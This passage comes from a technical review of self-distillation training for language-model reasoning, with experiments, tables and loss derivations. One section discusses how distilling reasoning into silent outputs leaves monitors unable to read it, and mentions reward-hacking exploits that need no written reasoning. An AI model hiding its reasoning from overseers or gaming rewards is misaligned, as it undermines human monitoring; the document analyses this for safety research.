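| Graphs like those in training (3 or 4 colours) | 88.7 | 11.5 |
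| Random graphs needing 6 colours | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Graphs with a few highly connected points, needing 6 colours | 26.2 | 10.6 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 87.0 |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions produced a student that coloured familiar graphs almost as well as the teacher, in answers of 68 tokens. The network can therefore colour these graphs without writing out its reasoning, perhaps because each colour it writes can depend on the earlier ones. But on the harder graphs the student scored far below the thinking teacher's 45% and 62%, and on school mathematics it wrote until it ran out of tokens and got nothing right. A developer who tested only on familiar problems would have concluded that the model had absorbed the reasoning.

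### Losing the written reasoning

When a model stops writing out its reasoning, people can no longer read it. For example, before Branch-Solve-Merge was distilled, a person who disagreed with a verdict could look at the criteria the model had listed and the score it gave on each. After distillation, the model writes only four tokens, so a reader can't tell from the output whether a verdict came from favouring longer responses or ignoring a factual error.

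The developer could instead run the original model with its prompt and read the explanation it writes. But that model has different weights and sometimes reaches a different verdict. The distilled judge agrees with people nine points more often than its teacher does, so the two must disagree on many cases.

Researchers can look for the missing steps inside the network, but this takes far more work than reading written reasoning. To find out how their model multiplied, Bai, Pres and colleagues changed single digits in the input to see which digits of the answer changed, trained probes to detect running sums in the model's internal state, and traced which earlier digits each part of the network used. They found that the first layer stored products of pairs of digits and the second collected the ones needed. They already knew the correct method and had only two layers to search, yet they describe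 their account as partial, so nobody could review a large model's everyday decisions this way.

Partial absorption can also make the remaining text harder to follow. Kalwar and colleagues report that traces from their partly trained students seemed disconnected, as if they began in the middle of the reasoning. This impression comes from reading examples, and they did not measure whether mistakes were harder for people or monitoring programs to spot.

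The wider claim that absorbing reasoning makes a model less safe to use is an argument, not a result of these experiments. It is stronger if written traces reveal a lot about how a model reaches its answers. Kalwar and colleagues cite several studies in which traces did not reliably reflect how a model reached its answer, or in which a wrong trace led to a correct answer. If traces mostly don't reflect the model's reasoning, an overseer loses little when they are removed.

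The limit on how much a model can compute without writing offers some protection. If a harmful plan needs many dependent steps, a model may be unable to work it out without writing something down, which gives a monitor a chance to catch it. Simple misconduct, such as the exploits in Biddulph and Carroll's reward-hacking experiments, doesn't require written reasoning. The judgements that Duan and colleagues' model absorbed most fully don't require it either, and they include whether to treat a request as harmful, where a reviewer might particularly want to see the reasons.

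## Why training towards correct answers can make reasoning worse

Kalwar and colleagues set out to shorten their model's written reasoning, but self-distillation can also shorten reasoning unintentionally. A teacher with a solution in its prompt has little reason to hesitate, try another method or check a step, so its student learns to leave these out. The student still needs them because its own prompt contains no solution.

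### What an informed teacher can pass on

Suppose a problem has several valid solutions and the teacher's prompt contains one of them, s. At some point in the student's attempt, let q_s(a) be the probability this teacher gives to token a, and p(a) the student's. Let q̄ be the average of q_s over all the solutions the prompt might have contained. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the expected forward KL has two parts:

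average of D(q_s ‖ p) = D(q̄ ‖ p) + average of D(q_s ‖ q̄)

The proof takes one step. Split ln(q_s/p) into ln(q_s/q̄) + ln(q̄/p), and averaging over the solutions turns the q_s that multiplies ln(q̄/p) into q̄.

Training can reduce D(q̄ ‖ p) to zero by making the student match the average teacher, but it cannot change the average of D(q_s ‖ q̄), which doesn't depend on the student. That average is the mutual information between the solution and the next token, which measures how much knowing the solution helps predict what the teacher will write next.

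Here is an invented case with two equally likely solutions, one that factors an expression and one that substitutes a variable.

| Next token | Teacher with factoring solution | Teacher with substitution solution | Average teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| substitute | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.35 |
| wait | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

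The expected KL is 0.66 nats. Training can remove 0.20 nats of this, and the other 0.46 is mutual information. The student does best by splitting evenly between the two methods, which is reasonable for a model that is not shown which method the solution used. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* proves that the average teacher is always at least as uncertain as the individual teachers are on average, so the student does not copy the individual teachers' confidence about which method to use.

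The student does copy any confidence that its two teachers share. Both teachers rarely write "wait", because each has a solution and nothing to reconsider. Training therefore lowers the student's probability for that word from 0.30 to 0.05, even though the student has no solution to rely on. This change reduces the part of the loss that training can remove, so a student can reach the lowest possible loss and still reason worse than before.

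Even a teacher that would always answer correctly can fail to teach the student anything. In an example from *PAST* (2026), an answer is a string of bits and is correct only if all the bits are the same. The student picks each bit at random, so it succeeds about once in 500 attempts at a ten-bit string. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and, at every position, gives all its probability to the attempt's last bit. If the teacher wrote its own answer this way, it would repeat that bit and always succeed. But the student's last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever bits came before it. Averaged over the student's attempts, the teacher therefore gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, as the student already does.

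Yang and colleagues argue that the remainder does damage even though it is a constant and has no gradient, because each training example contains one particular solution. The gradient from each example pulls the student towards that solution, and these pulls average to zero in theory but need not cancel over a real training run. Yang and colleagues expect the student to start guessing the hidden solution from the problem. In their experiments, a model trained with OPSD referred increasingly often over 100 steps to a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Its validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

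This is good evidence that information about the teacher's prompt leaks into the student, but weaker evidence that the student guesses particular solutions. Any teacher with a solution in its prompt might mention it, so the phrase could spread the same way as the missing "wait".

### Shorter and more confident answers

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's reasoning changes as its prompt gives it more information. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the small models that DeepSeek-AI trained on R1's answers, and chose 100 mathematics problems that the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. They counted how often it used ten words that usually express uncertainty, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

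| Added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Average length in tokens | Uncertainty words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning trace | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after seeing the solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the trace | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 |

With the full solution, uncertainty words became rarer even relative to the length of the answer, falling from about 14 to 5 per thousand tokens.

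Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. One copy learned from answers written without help, and another from answers written with the full solution in the prompt. The figures are percentage accuracies with no solution in the prompt.

| Training answers | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
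| Unguided | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Solution-guided | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

All the training answers were correct, so errors in them cannot explain the collapse. However, the guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing expressions of uncertainty from the effect of learning to write less.

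On-policy training caused smaller but still serious losses. Kim and colleagues trained models with SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems, using a frozen teacher with the full solution in its prompt. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 41% (relative) for the DeepSeek model and, with thinking mode on, by 46% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from a different family, also got worse with SDPO.

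With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B already wrote short answers that expressed little uncertainty, so training had less of it to remove. Accuracy fell from 25% to 23% on AIME but rose from 67% to 73% on the easier AMC contest, where answers also became about half as long.

One AIME problem shows what can go wrong. It asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, when each row and column is read as a number, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. The SDPO-trained model worked out that the top row's digits must sum to 8 and that each column's digits must sum to 9. It then counted ten possibilities for each column and answered 1,000, leaving out the condition on the top row. It checked its work only against the example in the question, which satisfies both conditions. A top row of zeros would have exposed the mistake, since the columns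 would then add up to 27. The GRPO-trained model repeatedly rechecked its constraints and found the right answer, 45.

Two further measurements suggest that more than vocabulary had changed. The average entropy of the DeepSeek model's next-token distribution, which measures its uncertainty about the next token, fell from 0.378 to 0.248 under SDPO and rose to 0.401 under GRPO. The self-teacher's predictions also differed unusually strongly from the student's on uncertainty words. For "Hmm" at the start of a sentence, the KL divergence between their predictions was nearly seven times the average.

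Kim and colleagues tested whether losing these words causes harm by training the same model with GRPO but giving each of the ten words a negative advantage, even in correct attempts. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO, so suppressing the words can damage reasoning. We can't tell from this test how much of SDPO's damage comes from suppressing them, because SDPO also changes many other probabilities.

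When the prompt told the teacher to reason from scratch and include as much uncertainty as possible, its answers grew only to 3,098 tokens with 31 uncertainty words, and students trained with this prompt still lost much of their accuracy. Letting the teacher's weights slowly follow the student's made the losses larger, because the teacher became more confident as the student did. Hübotter and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a slowly updated teacher worked about as well as a frozen one for programming.

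### Why chemistry improved

SDPO also shortened answers in chemistry, but Hübotter and colleagues found that it greatly improved accuracy there. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions are of the same types. A model that has practised balancing hundreds of reactions may not need to stop and consider whether it has chosen the right method. Kim and colleagues trained their mathematics models on a much more varied set, then tested them on unfamiliar contest problems.

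They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, its training score fell behind GRPO's as the answers continued to shorten. SDPO lowered the model's scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, which were out-of-distribution, however many problems it trained on, and the drop was largest with the fewest problems.

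Self-distillation thus looks best on familiar problems, and does the most harm on other problems, when the training set is narrow. The experiment supports Kim and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it, because they varied the number of mathematics problems and did not train on a wider range of chemistry problems. Chemistry may also need less trial and error than competition mathematics.

### Models that already reason at length

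In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that write long reasoning traces. During training, the student wrote up to 4,096 tokens per problem with thinking on, and the teacher's prompt contained a full solution. At test time, the models could write up to 38,912 tokens. The table gives percentage accuracies averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 95% intervals that account for the choice of test problems.

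| Model | Before | After OPSD | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | −6.4 (−9.5 to −3.7) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | −5.7 (−8.8 to −2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −5.8 (−9.0 to −2.8) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | −3.7 (−6.5 to −1.0) |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | −0.8 (−2.8 to +1.1) |

The largest relative drop is 17%. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that changing only the random seed can move a score on a thirty-problem contest by up to fifteen points. Kaur and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging sixteen attempts at each problem. They also repeated the training with three seeds, and every run scored below the original model. The evidence is strong for Qwen3 but not for OLMo, whose interval includes zero. OLMo's thinking model improved by 1.6 points on average when trained on Countdown, a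 number puzzle.

The trained models did worse than the originals only when the token limit allowed long reasoning. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, they did as well as the originals or better, because they wasted fewer tokens. With 32,000 or more, the originals kept improving, while the trained models gained much less. A developer who tested only with a short limit could have concluded that the training had improved the models.

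The self-teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, also writes much shorter answers, but it still solves the problems. The student learns the teacher's brevity far more reliably than its accuracy.

Kaur and colleagues looked for the cause at "forks", points where the reasoning could plausibly continue in several ways. They counted a position as a fork if the teacher gave its most likely token a probability below 0.25. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, adding a full solution to the teacher's prompt cut the typical share of forks from 8.3% of positions to 3.5%. For an instruction-tuned model without a thinking mode, the share stayed near 6%. This may be why self-distillation does less harm to models that do not reason at length.

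At some forks in the reasoning, a teacher given the solution penalized changes of direction that a teacher without it had generally supported. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the student changed course with the word "but". The teacher with the solution gave that word a log-probability 12.7 lower than the student did, which makes it more than 300,000 times less likely under the teacher.

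After training, the models used words for checking, such as "verify", less often (1.35 times per thousand tokens, down from 1.63), and words for backtracking about as often as before. Their average output shrank by about a fifth, from 19,395 tokens to 15,391, which explains most of the drop in checking and backtracking. Kaur and colleagues say their analysis does not prove that losing forks caused the drop in accuracy.

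The same thing happens with an outside teacher. When Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B without seeing the solution, the student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the teacher's prompt included the solution, the average instead fell to 35.0%. Both runs had the same limit of 4,096 tokens, so the short training attempts cannot fully explain the drop. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes a milder case with thinking off, in which a 4B teacher improved a 1.7B student either way, but by less when the teacher had the solution.

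These results help explain why Zhao and colleagues saw gains from OPSD, since they had thinking mode on only for the teacher during training. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking mode off for Qwen3-4B's training attempts, its average stayed at 59%. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) found no lasting gain from OPSD at any of three model sizes when the teacher's scoring, the student's attempts and the final test all used the same mode. A teacher in thinking mode can pass on careful reasoning to a student that is not using it, and this may outweigh what the solution suppresses.

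### Giving the teacher less information

The simplest remedy is to put less in the teacher's prompt. When Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer, the models stayed closer to their original accuracy at long limits and shortened their reasoning less, but they also gained less at short limits. Kim and colleagues also reduced the damage by removing the reasoning trace from the solution, but the DeepSeek model still ended below its original accuracy.

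If the teacher and student use the same thinking mode, removing too much of the teacher's extra context leaves it with nothing to teach. The aim is to find context that still benefits the model after it is removed from the prompt, and the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) compares full solutions with plans and lists of subproblems, and warns that a model which solves problems well with such help can still be a bad teacher. A bigger gap between teacher and student isn't a good sign either, since *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* found that adding context can widen the gap without making the guidance more useful.

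Another idea is to cancel out the confidence a teacher gains from having any solution, right or wrong. *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) describes a method that contrasts a teacher given a correct solution with one given an incorrect solution. If both teachers give "wait" a low probability merely because they have a solution, the contrast removes that effect and keeps the effects that depend on the solution being right.

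### Letting the verifier set the direction

In OPSD, the teacher decides whether each token becomes more or less likely, and whether the attempt succeeded makes no difference. Yang and colleagues' alternative, RLSD, gives that decision to a verifier. It keeps the sign of GRPO's advantage A, and the teacher changes only its size. For each token the student wrote, the method computes a weight

w = q/p if A is positive, and w = p/q if A is negative,

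where q and p are the teacher's and student's probabilities for that token. It limits w to between 0.8 and 1.2, then replaces A with

A × [(1 − λ) + λw]

where λ sets how much influence the teacher has.

The word "wait" in the example above has p = 0.30 and q = 0.05, so SDPO's basic score for it is ln(0.05/0.30) = −1.79, which discourages the word. In RLSD, w is 0.17 if the word appears in a correct attempt, and the limit raises this to 0.8. With λ = 0.5, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +1.56, so training still encourages "wait", only slightly less than GRPO would. In a wrong attempt, an advantage of −0.58 would become −0.64.

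Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which takes images as well as text. The figures are average accuracy, in percent, on five tests of reasoning about images.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.49 |
| OPSD | 52.49 |
| SDPO | 52.74 |
| GRPO and OPSD losses added together | 52.91 |
| GRPO | 53.86 |
| RLSD | 56.18 |

Adding the two losses did worse than GRPO alone, which suggests that how a method combines the signals matters. But RLSD's lead over GRPO is surprisingly large given how little its teacher contributes. λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, so the teacher can change an advantage by at most 10%, and cannot change it at all after step 50. The comparison with OPSD also changes both the method and the teacher's information, because RLSD's teacher was given only the final answer while OPSD's was given a full reasoning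 trace from a 235B model.

*CEPO* (2026) restates this remedy and reports worse results for the original methods. OPSD and SDPO both scored below the untrained model on four of five tests. *Rebellious Student* (2026) goes further and reverses the teacher's signal to encourage exploration.

*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model, the critic, predicts how likely an unfinished attempt is to succeed. VASPO shows the critic the solution, but trains it to predict how often the student succeeds without seeing the solution. A token that only a model with the solution could build on should then earn little credit. The self-teacher may adjust the size of some positive advantages, as in RLSD. On six mathematics tests, VASPO beat ordinary PPO by 2.59 points with a 4B Qwen3 model and 1.81 points with a 7B OLMo model. OPSD lowered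 both models' average scores.

### Choosing which attempts the teacher corrects

A developer can also keep the self-teacher's full guidance but apply it to only some attempts. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SRPO, which sends correct attempts to GRPO and failed ones to SDPO. A failed attempt goes to SDPO only if another attempt at the same problem succeeded and can be included in the teacher's prompt.

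They argue that a correct attempt needs no correction. If a student solves a problem by factoring and the teacher's prompt contains a solution by substitution, training the student to match the teacher pushes it away from a method that worked. In chemistry, applying SDPO only to failed attempts kept most of its benefit, while applying it only to correct attempts lowered accuracy and made training unstable.

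The methods were compared on four sciences and on choosing software tools. The figures are the best average accuracies, in per cent, within each training time.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, 1 hour | Qwen3-8B, 10 hours | Qwen3-4B, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.8 | 74.0 | 69.7 |
| SDPO | 64.8 | 71.1 | 66.7 |
| SRPO | 66.9 | 77.4 | 74.2 |

SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first but stopped improving after five hours. Part of SRPO's gain comes from routing and the rest from weighting tokens. Without the weighting, the 8B model reached 75.6% after ten hours. When Li and colleagues mixed the advantages from SDPO and GRPO on every attempt instead of routing, it reached only 72.3%.

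SRPO has not been tested on questions that differ from its training questions, which is the test that matters most here. Kim and colleagues found that losing expressions of uncertainty does little harm when the test and training questions are similar. SRPO's weighting may even be risky in competition mathematics, because it gives more influence to tokens where the teacher is confident, and a teacher with the solution may be confident because of information the student doesn't have.

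*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* recommends the opposite routing. Its method, OASIS, applies the self-teacher mostly to attempts that a verifier has marked correct. The paper bases this on an experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B continued its own attempts from partway through. When continuing failed attempts, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution in its prompt and 37% without. When continuing successful attempts, it did so 99% and 95% of the time. The teacher therefore depends on the solution, which the student cannot see, mainly in failed attempts, where the student is least able to imitate it. OASIS improved three sizes of Qwen3 by 3.2 to 3.8 points on competition mathematics, and unlike OPSD's, its gain did not shrink in the largest model.

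The two findings may be compatible. OASIS kept Zhao and colleagues' combination of thinking modes, and at 1.7B the difference in mode accounted for 55% of the KL between teacher and student. Its student may have mainly learned how a thinking model writes, which it could safely learn from correct attempts. Li and colleagues needed the teacher to correct mistakes, which only failed attempts contain.

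It is uncertain whether a model can recognize the errors in a student's attempt. Qiu and Agarwal gave Qwen3 models partial attempts that contained a mathematical error. With the solution in their prompts, the models reached a valid answer 75% to 89% of the time. But when asked whether the work in a similar set of attempts was correct, they noticed only 13% to 26% of the errors. These models could often reach the right answer without identifying what the student had done wrong, although a model's token probabilities may reflect an error that it doesn't report in words.

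## What the student learns from its prompted self

Zhao and colleagues expected self-distillation to work because the teacher is given the solution and the student isn't. But having the solution also changes how the teacher writes, including how often it hesitates and how soon it stops. The student might improve by picking up this different way of reasoning, without learning anything from the solution itself. One way to test this is to give the teacher a solution to a different problem.

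### A solution to a different problem

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tried this with OPSD. The student attempts problem A as usual. The teacher's prompt contains A, followed by a different problem B with its solution and a statement that B is neither a solution nor a hint for A. Nothing else in the training changes.

With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B scored 28.47% on AIME 2024 before training. After training, it scored 45.00% when the teacher had the matching solutions and 55.83% when the teacher had solutions to other problems. The accuracies in the table are percentages averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

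| Model | Untrained | Right solution | Solution to another problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (tested with thinking on) | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking off) | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (thinking off) | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

Each model attempted every problem 48 times, so random variation in the sampled answers cannot explain the larger gaps. But each trained model's score comes from a single training run, and a second run might give a different result.

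The 1.7B model improved mainly on problems it could already solve some of the time. Before training, it never solved 22 of the 90 problems in 48 attempts. In more than a thousand attempts at those 22 problems, each trained version succeeded only three times.

### Which texts help

Ichihara and colleagues then varied the teacher's text for Qwen3-4B, with thinking mode off for both teacher and student.

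| Text in the teacher's prompt, besides the problem | AIME 2024 | Average of three contests |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 23.2 | 18.7 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Final answer only | 18.7 | 15.3 |
| Right solution | 30.8 | 23.1 |
| Solutions to other mathematics problems | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| One algebra problem, the same every time | 35.8 | 28.5 |
| The same algebra problem, solved wrongly | 36.0 | 29.6 |
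| The same algebra problem, solved at length | 33.9 | 26.0 |
| "Compute 1 + 1", with its solution | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 15.9 |

The algebra problem asks for the smallest a + b + c when a, b and c are positive integers and a/77 + b/91 + c/143 = 1. The correct answer is 79, but the faulty solution makes one false claim partway through and arrives at 81. The student it produced was still at least as good as the student produced with the correct solution. The teacher's example therefore did not have to be relevant, varied or correct.

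The example did have to be a substantial piece of mathematics. After training with physics examples, only about half of the student's outputs contained an answer in the required format, and many repeated themselves without ending. The change of subject may not be the cause, because the physics solutions also differed from the mathematics ones in notation, length and source, and Ichihara and colleagues had not checked that they were correct.

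The collapse when the teacher saw only the problem is harder to understand. Teacher and student then had the same weights, the same information and the same thinking mode, so the student should have had almost nothing to learn. Instead, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Qwen3-1.7B, whose teacher was in thinking mode, did not collapse when its teacher saw only the problem. Its average rose from 36.9% to 41.0%, about as much as when its teacher saw either kind of solution.

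### What the capped loss aims at

The loss may have caused the collapse. Ichihara and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' capped forward KL, which can push a student away from its teacher. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* derives the distribution that this loss moves the student toward instead of the teacher's.

Take one position in the student's attempt, with teacher probabilities q and student probabilities p. Let C be the set of tokens whose contribution to the KL, q ln(q/p), is above the cap, and let Q be the teacher's total probability on those tokens. Their contributions are now constants, so only the other tokens produce a gradient. Raising the logit of token j changes ln p(j) by 1 − p(j) per unit and the log-probability of every other token by −p(j). Adding up the uncapped terms gives these gradients:

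(1 − Q) p(j) − q(j), if j is outside C

(1 − Q) p(j), if j is in C

Ordinary forward KL towards a target r has the gradient p(j) − r(j). The capped loss therefore has the same gradient as ordinary KL towards

r(j) = q(j) + Q p(j), if j is outside C

r(j) = Q p(j), if j is in C

These values sum to 1, so r is a proper distribution. Because Q is less than 1, the target for every capped token is below the student's current probability, even though the teacher assigns these tokens more probability than the student does.

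In the earlier example of a teacher with a factoring solution, the student gives "factor", "substitute" and "wait" probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, while the teacher gives them 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. "Factor" contributes 0.85 nats, far above the cap, so Q is 0.9. The targets for the three words become 0.315, 0.365 and 0.32. Ordinary KL would push "wait" down towards 0.05, but the capped loss raises it slightly.

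The target changes as the student changes, so the effect can build up. In their study of clipping, Huang and colleagues prove that if the same tokens stay capped, the loss is lowest when the student gives them zero probability. In their matched training runs, students trained with a cap produced 25 to 450 times as many endlessly repeating answers as students trained without one. Once a repetition had started, the capped students were less likely than their teachers to stop repeating.

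Ichihara and colleagues used a cap of 0.05 for the 1.7B model, but one millionth for the 4B model and one ten-millionth for the 8B model. A cap that small makes the loss unstable even when teacher and student almost agree. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.499 and 0.501. The first token contributes about 0.001 to the loss, which is below a cap of 0.05 but far above one millionth. With the smaller cap, training pushes the student toward about 0.25 and 0.75, much further from the teacher than it started.

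This could explain why the student collapsed when its teacher saw only the problem, though Ichihara and colleagues did not test it. A slight mismatch from rounding or from the layout of the prompts would grow, with no example to steer the change in a useful direction. The lengths of the students' answers also fit this explanation. If a short example makes the teacher favour short answers, a student that moves away from the teacher will write long ones. The student wrote an average of 19,029 tokens with the 18-token solution to 1 + 1, 6,428 with the 204-token algebra solution and 5,773 with the 742-token one.

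The 4B results also depended on the placement of the filler tokens that make prompts in a batch equally long. Ichihara and colleagues reran the training with the filler before each prompt instead of after it. On AIME 2024, the score with other problems' solutions rose from 31.5% to 41.1%, while the score with the right solutions fell from 30.8% to 27.8%.

### Training the student to move away from its teacher

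*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* tested whether the student improves because it moves away from the teacher. Thinking mode was off in all its self-distillation experiments, and the teacher had a full solution. Without a cap, the student moved towards the teacher and got worse, as Kim and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues had found. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%, and its answers shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500. With a cap of one ten-millionth, the KL between student and teacher grew during training. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers more than doubled in length.

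The researchers then designed a method that moves the student away on purpose, called Teacher Reversal Alignment. Its target is

r(j) ∝ p(j) × [p(j) / q(j)]ⁿ

where n sets the strength of the push. A token that the student likes more than the teacher does becomes more likely still. The table applies each method to the factoring example.

| Next token | Student now | Teacher (target of ordinary KL) | Target of capped KL | Reversal, n = 0.1 | Reversal, n = 1 |
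|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.350 | 0.900 | 0.315 | 0.289 | 0.031 |
| substitute | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.365 | 0.386 | 0.559 |
| wait | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.320 | 0.326 | 0.410 |

In this example, the capped loss acts much like a weak reversal.

With n = 1, Qwen3-8B reached 62.9% on AIME 2024 after 40 training steps. By step 60, all three models scored zero because every answer hit the 32,768-token limit. With n = 0.1, Qwen3-8B peaked at 73.3%.

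Giving the teacher solutions to unrelated problems also worked. With n = 1, the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models reached 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% after 30 steps, compared with peaks of 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9% when the teacher had the right solutions. The unrelated solutions may have done better because they had a weaker effect on the teacher, and reversing a weaker effect is like choosing a smaller n. Of the tokens that both kinds of solution clearly affected, more than 91% shifted in the same direction. But for the 24 words that each kind affected most often, the average change in log-probability was 0.27 with unrelated solutions and 0.44 with the right ones.

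Longer answers were not enough by themselves. In another test, the 1.7B model's teacher was given only a final answer, which matched the student's, instead of a full solution. Reversal again made the student write up to the limit, but its accuracy peaked at 16.3%. A full solution had lowered the log-probability of "wait" by 1.04, while a matching answer lowered it by only 0.34 and made stopping slightly more likely. So reversal restores words for reconsidering when the teacher has a solution, but mostly delays the end of the response when it has only an answer.

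These results come from one training seed, and the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its score on AIME 2024, which has only thirty problems. Choosing it this way inflates the headline figures. The researchers also tested the chosen checkpoints on six other benchmarks. Across all seven, the 8B model averaged 49.7% before training, 62.2% after capped OPSD and 76.4% after reversal. It gained less outside mathematics, rising 5.5 points on a test of logical reasoning.

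*Rebellious Student* describes a more cautious form of reversal that uses a verifier. It starts from GRPO and changes the advantages only in correct attempts, using the RLSD formula with w set to p/q instead of q/p. In the factoring example, p/q is 6 for "wait". With w limited to 2 and λ = 0.5, an advantage of +1.73 becomes +2.60, where RLSD would have reduced it to +1.56. The reasoning is that if the student disagreed with an informed teacher and still succeeded, its choice was probably a good one. Reversing the signal in failed attempts too made answers grow without limit, and training collapsed at around step 40.

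### An ability the model already had

Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode, which the reversal experiments kept off, so its rise from 27% to 74% on AIME is less remarkable than it would be for a model that had no better way to solve the problems. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives baseline scores for the same three models, and these match other measurements made with thinking mode on. For example, its 8B average over the three contests is 62.1%, close to the 61.8% reported by Zhao and colleagues. The table compares scores on AIME 2024.

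| Model | Untrained, thinking off | Capped OPSD, thinking off | Reversal, thinking off | Untrained, thinking on (Tian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4 | 18.3 | 41.0 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 27.5 | 67.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1 | 48.5 | 73.8 | 75.3 |

One team sampled 16 answers per problem and the other 12, and checkpoint selection favours the reversal scores. Even so, no model trained by reversal outscored its untrained version running in thinking mode, and the same is true on AIME 2025. The simplest explanation is that training taught the models to reason at length in a mode where they normally do not.

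Other results support this. In *Rebellious Student*, ordinary GRPO with no teacher raised Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off from 25.2% to 70.2% on AIME 2024. The verifier's marks were enough to bring out the ability, and adding the reversed teacher gained only 0.4 points more. The reversed teacher helped more with Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had only general pretraining. GRPO alone raised that model from 9.6% to 15.0%, and adding the reversed teacher raised it to 22.5%. That gain is harder to explain as the return of a thinking mode, but the final score is also far lower.

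When Ichihara and colleagues tested their 4B models with thinking mode on, after training them with it off, most of the benefit disappeared. On AIME 2025, the untrained model scored 67.4%, while the student trained with correct solutions scored 64.0% and the one trained with other solutions scored 64.2%. On HMMT, the students scored one to two points above the untrained model.

### Evidence that the content matters

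Other experiments suggest that a student can gain something from the text's content. Kara and Ersoy trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard problems without a cap on the loss, so their student did move towards its teacher. The student scored 5.27 points higher with the step-by-step critiques described earlier than with reference solutions, and 16.11 points higher than with GRPO. Majority voting over the student's twelve answers to each problem gave an accuracy of 56.7% with critiques, 43.3% with reference solutions and 26.7% with GRPO.

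Kara and Ersoy looked at individual tokens to find out why. When the student had solved a problem correctly, a teacher with a reference solution still lowered the probability of nearly everything the student had written, because the solution used different wording and notation. A teacher with the critique raised the probability of the correct steps and sharply lowered the probability just after a mistake. The critique had to leave out the wrong step, because if it quoted the mistake in full and then corrected it, the teacher tended to copy the mistake and gave it a high probability.

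The small test limits the evidence. With thirty problems and twelve attempts at each, the 5.27-point lead is 19 attempts out of 360. The teacher was also in thinking mode while the student was not, so some of the lead over GRPO may come from this difference. Kara and Ersoy did not check this by training a student with a thinking teacher and no added text.

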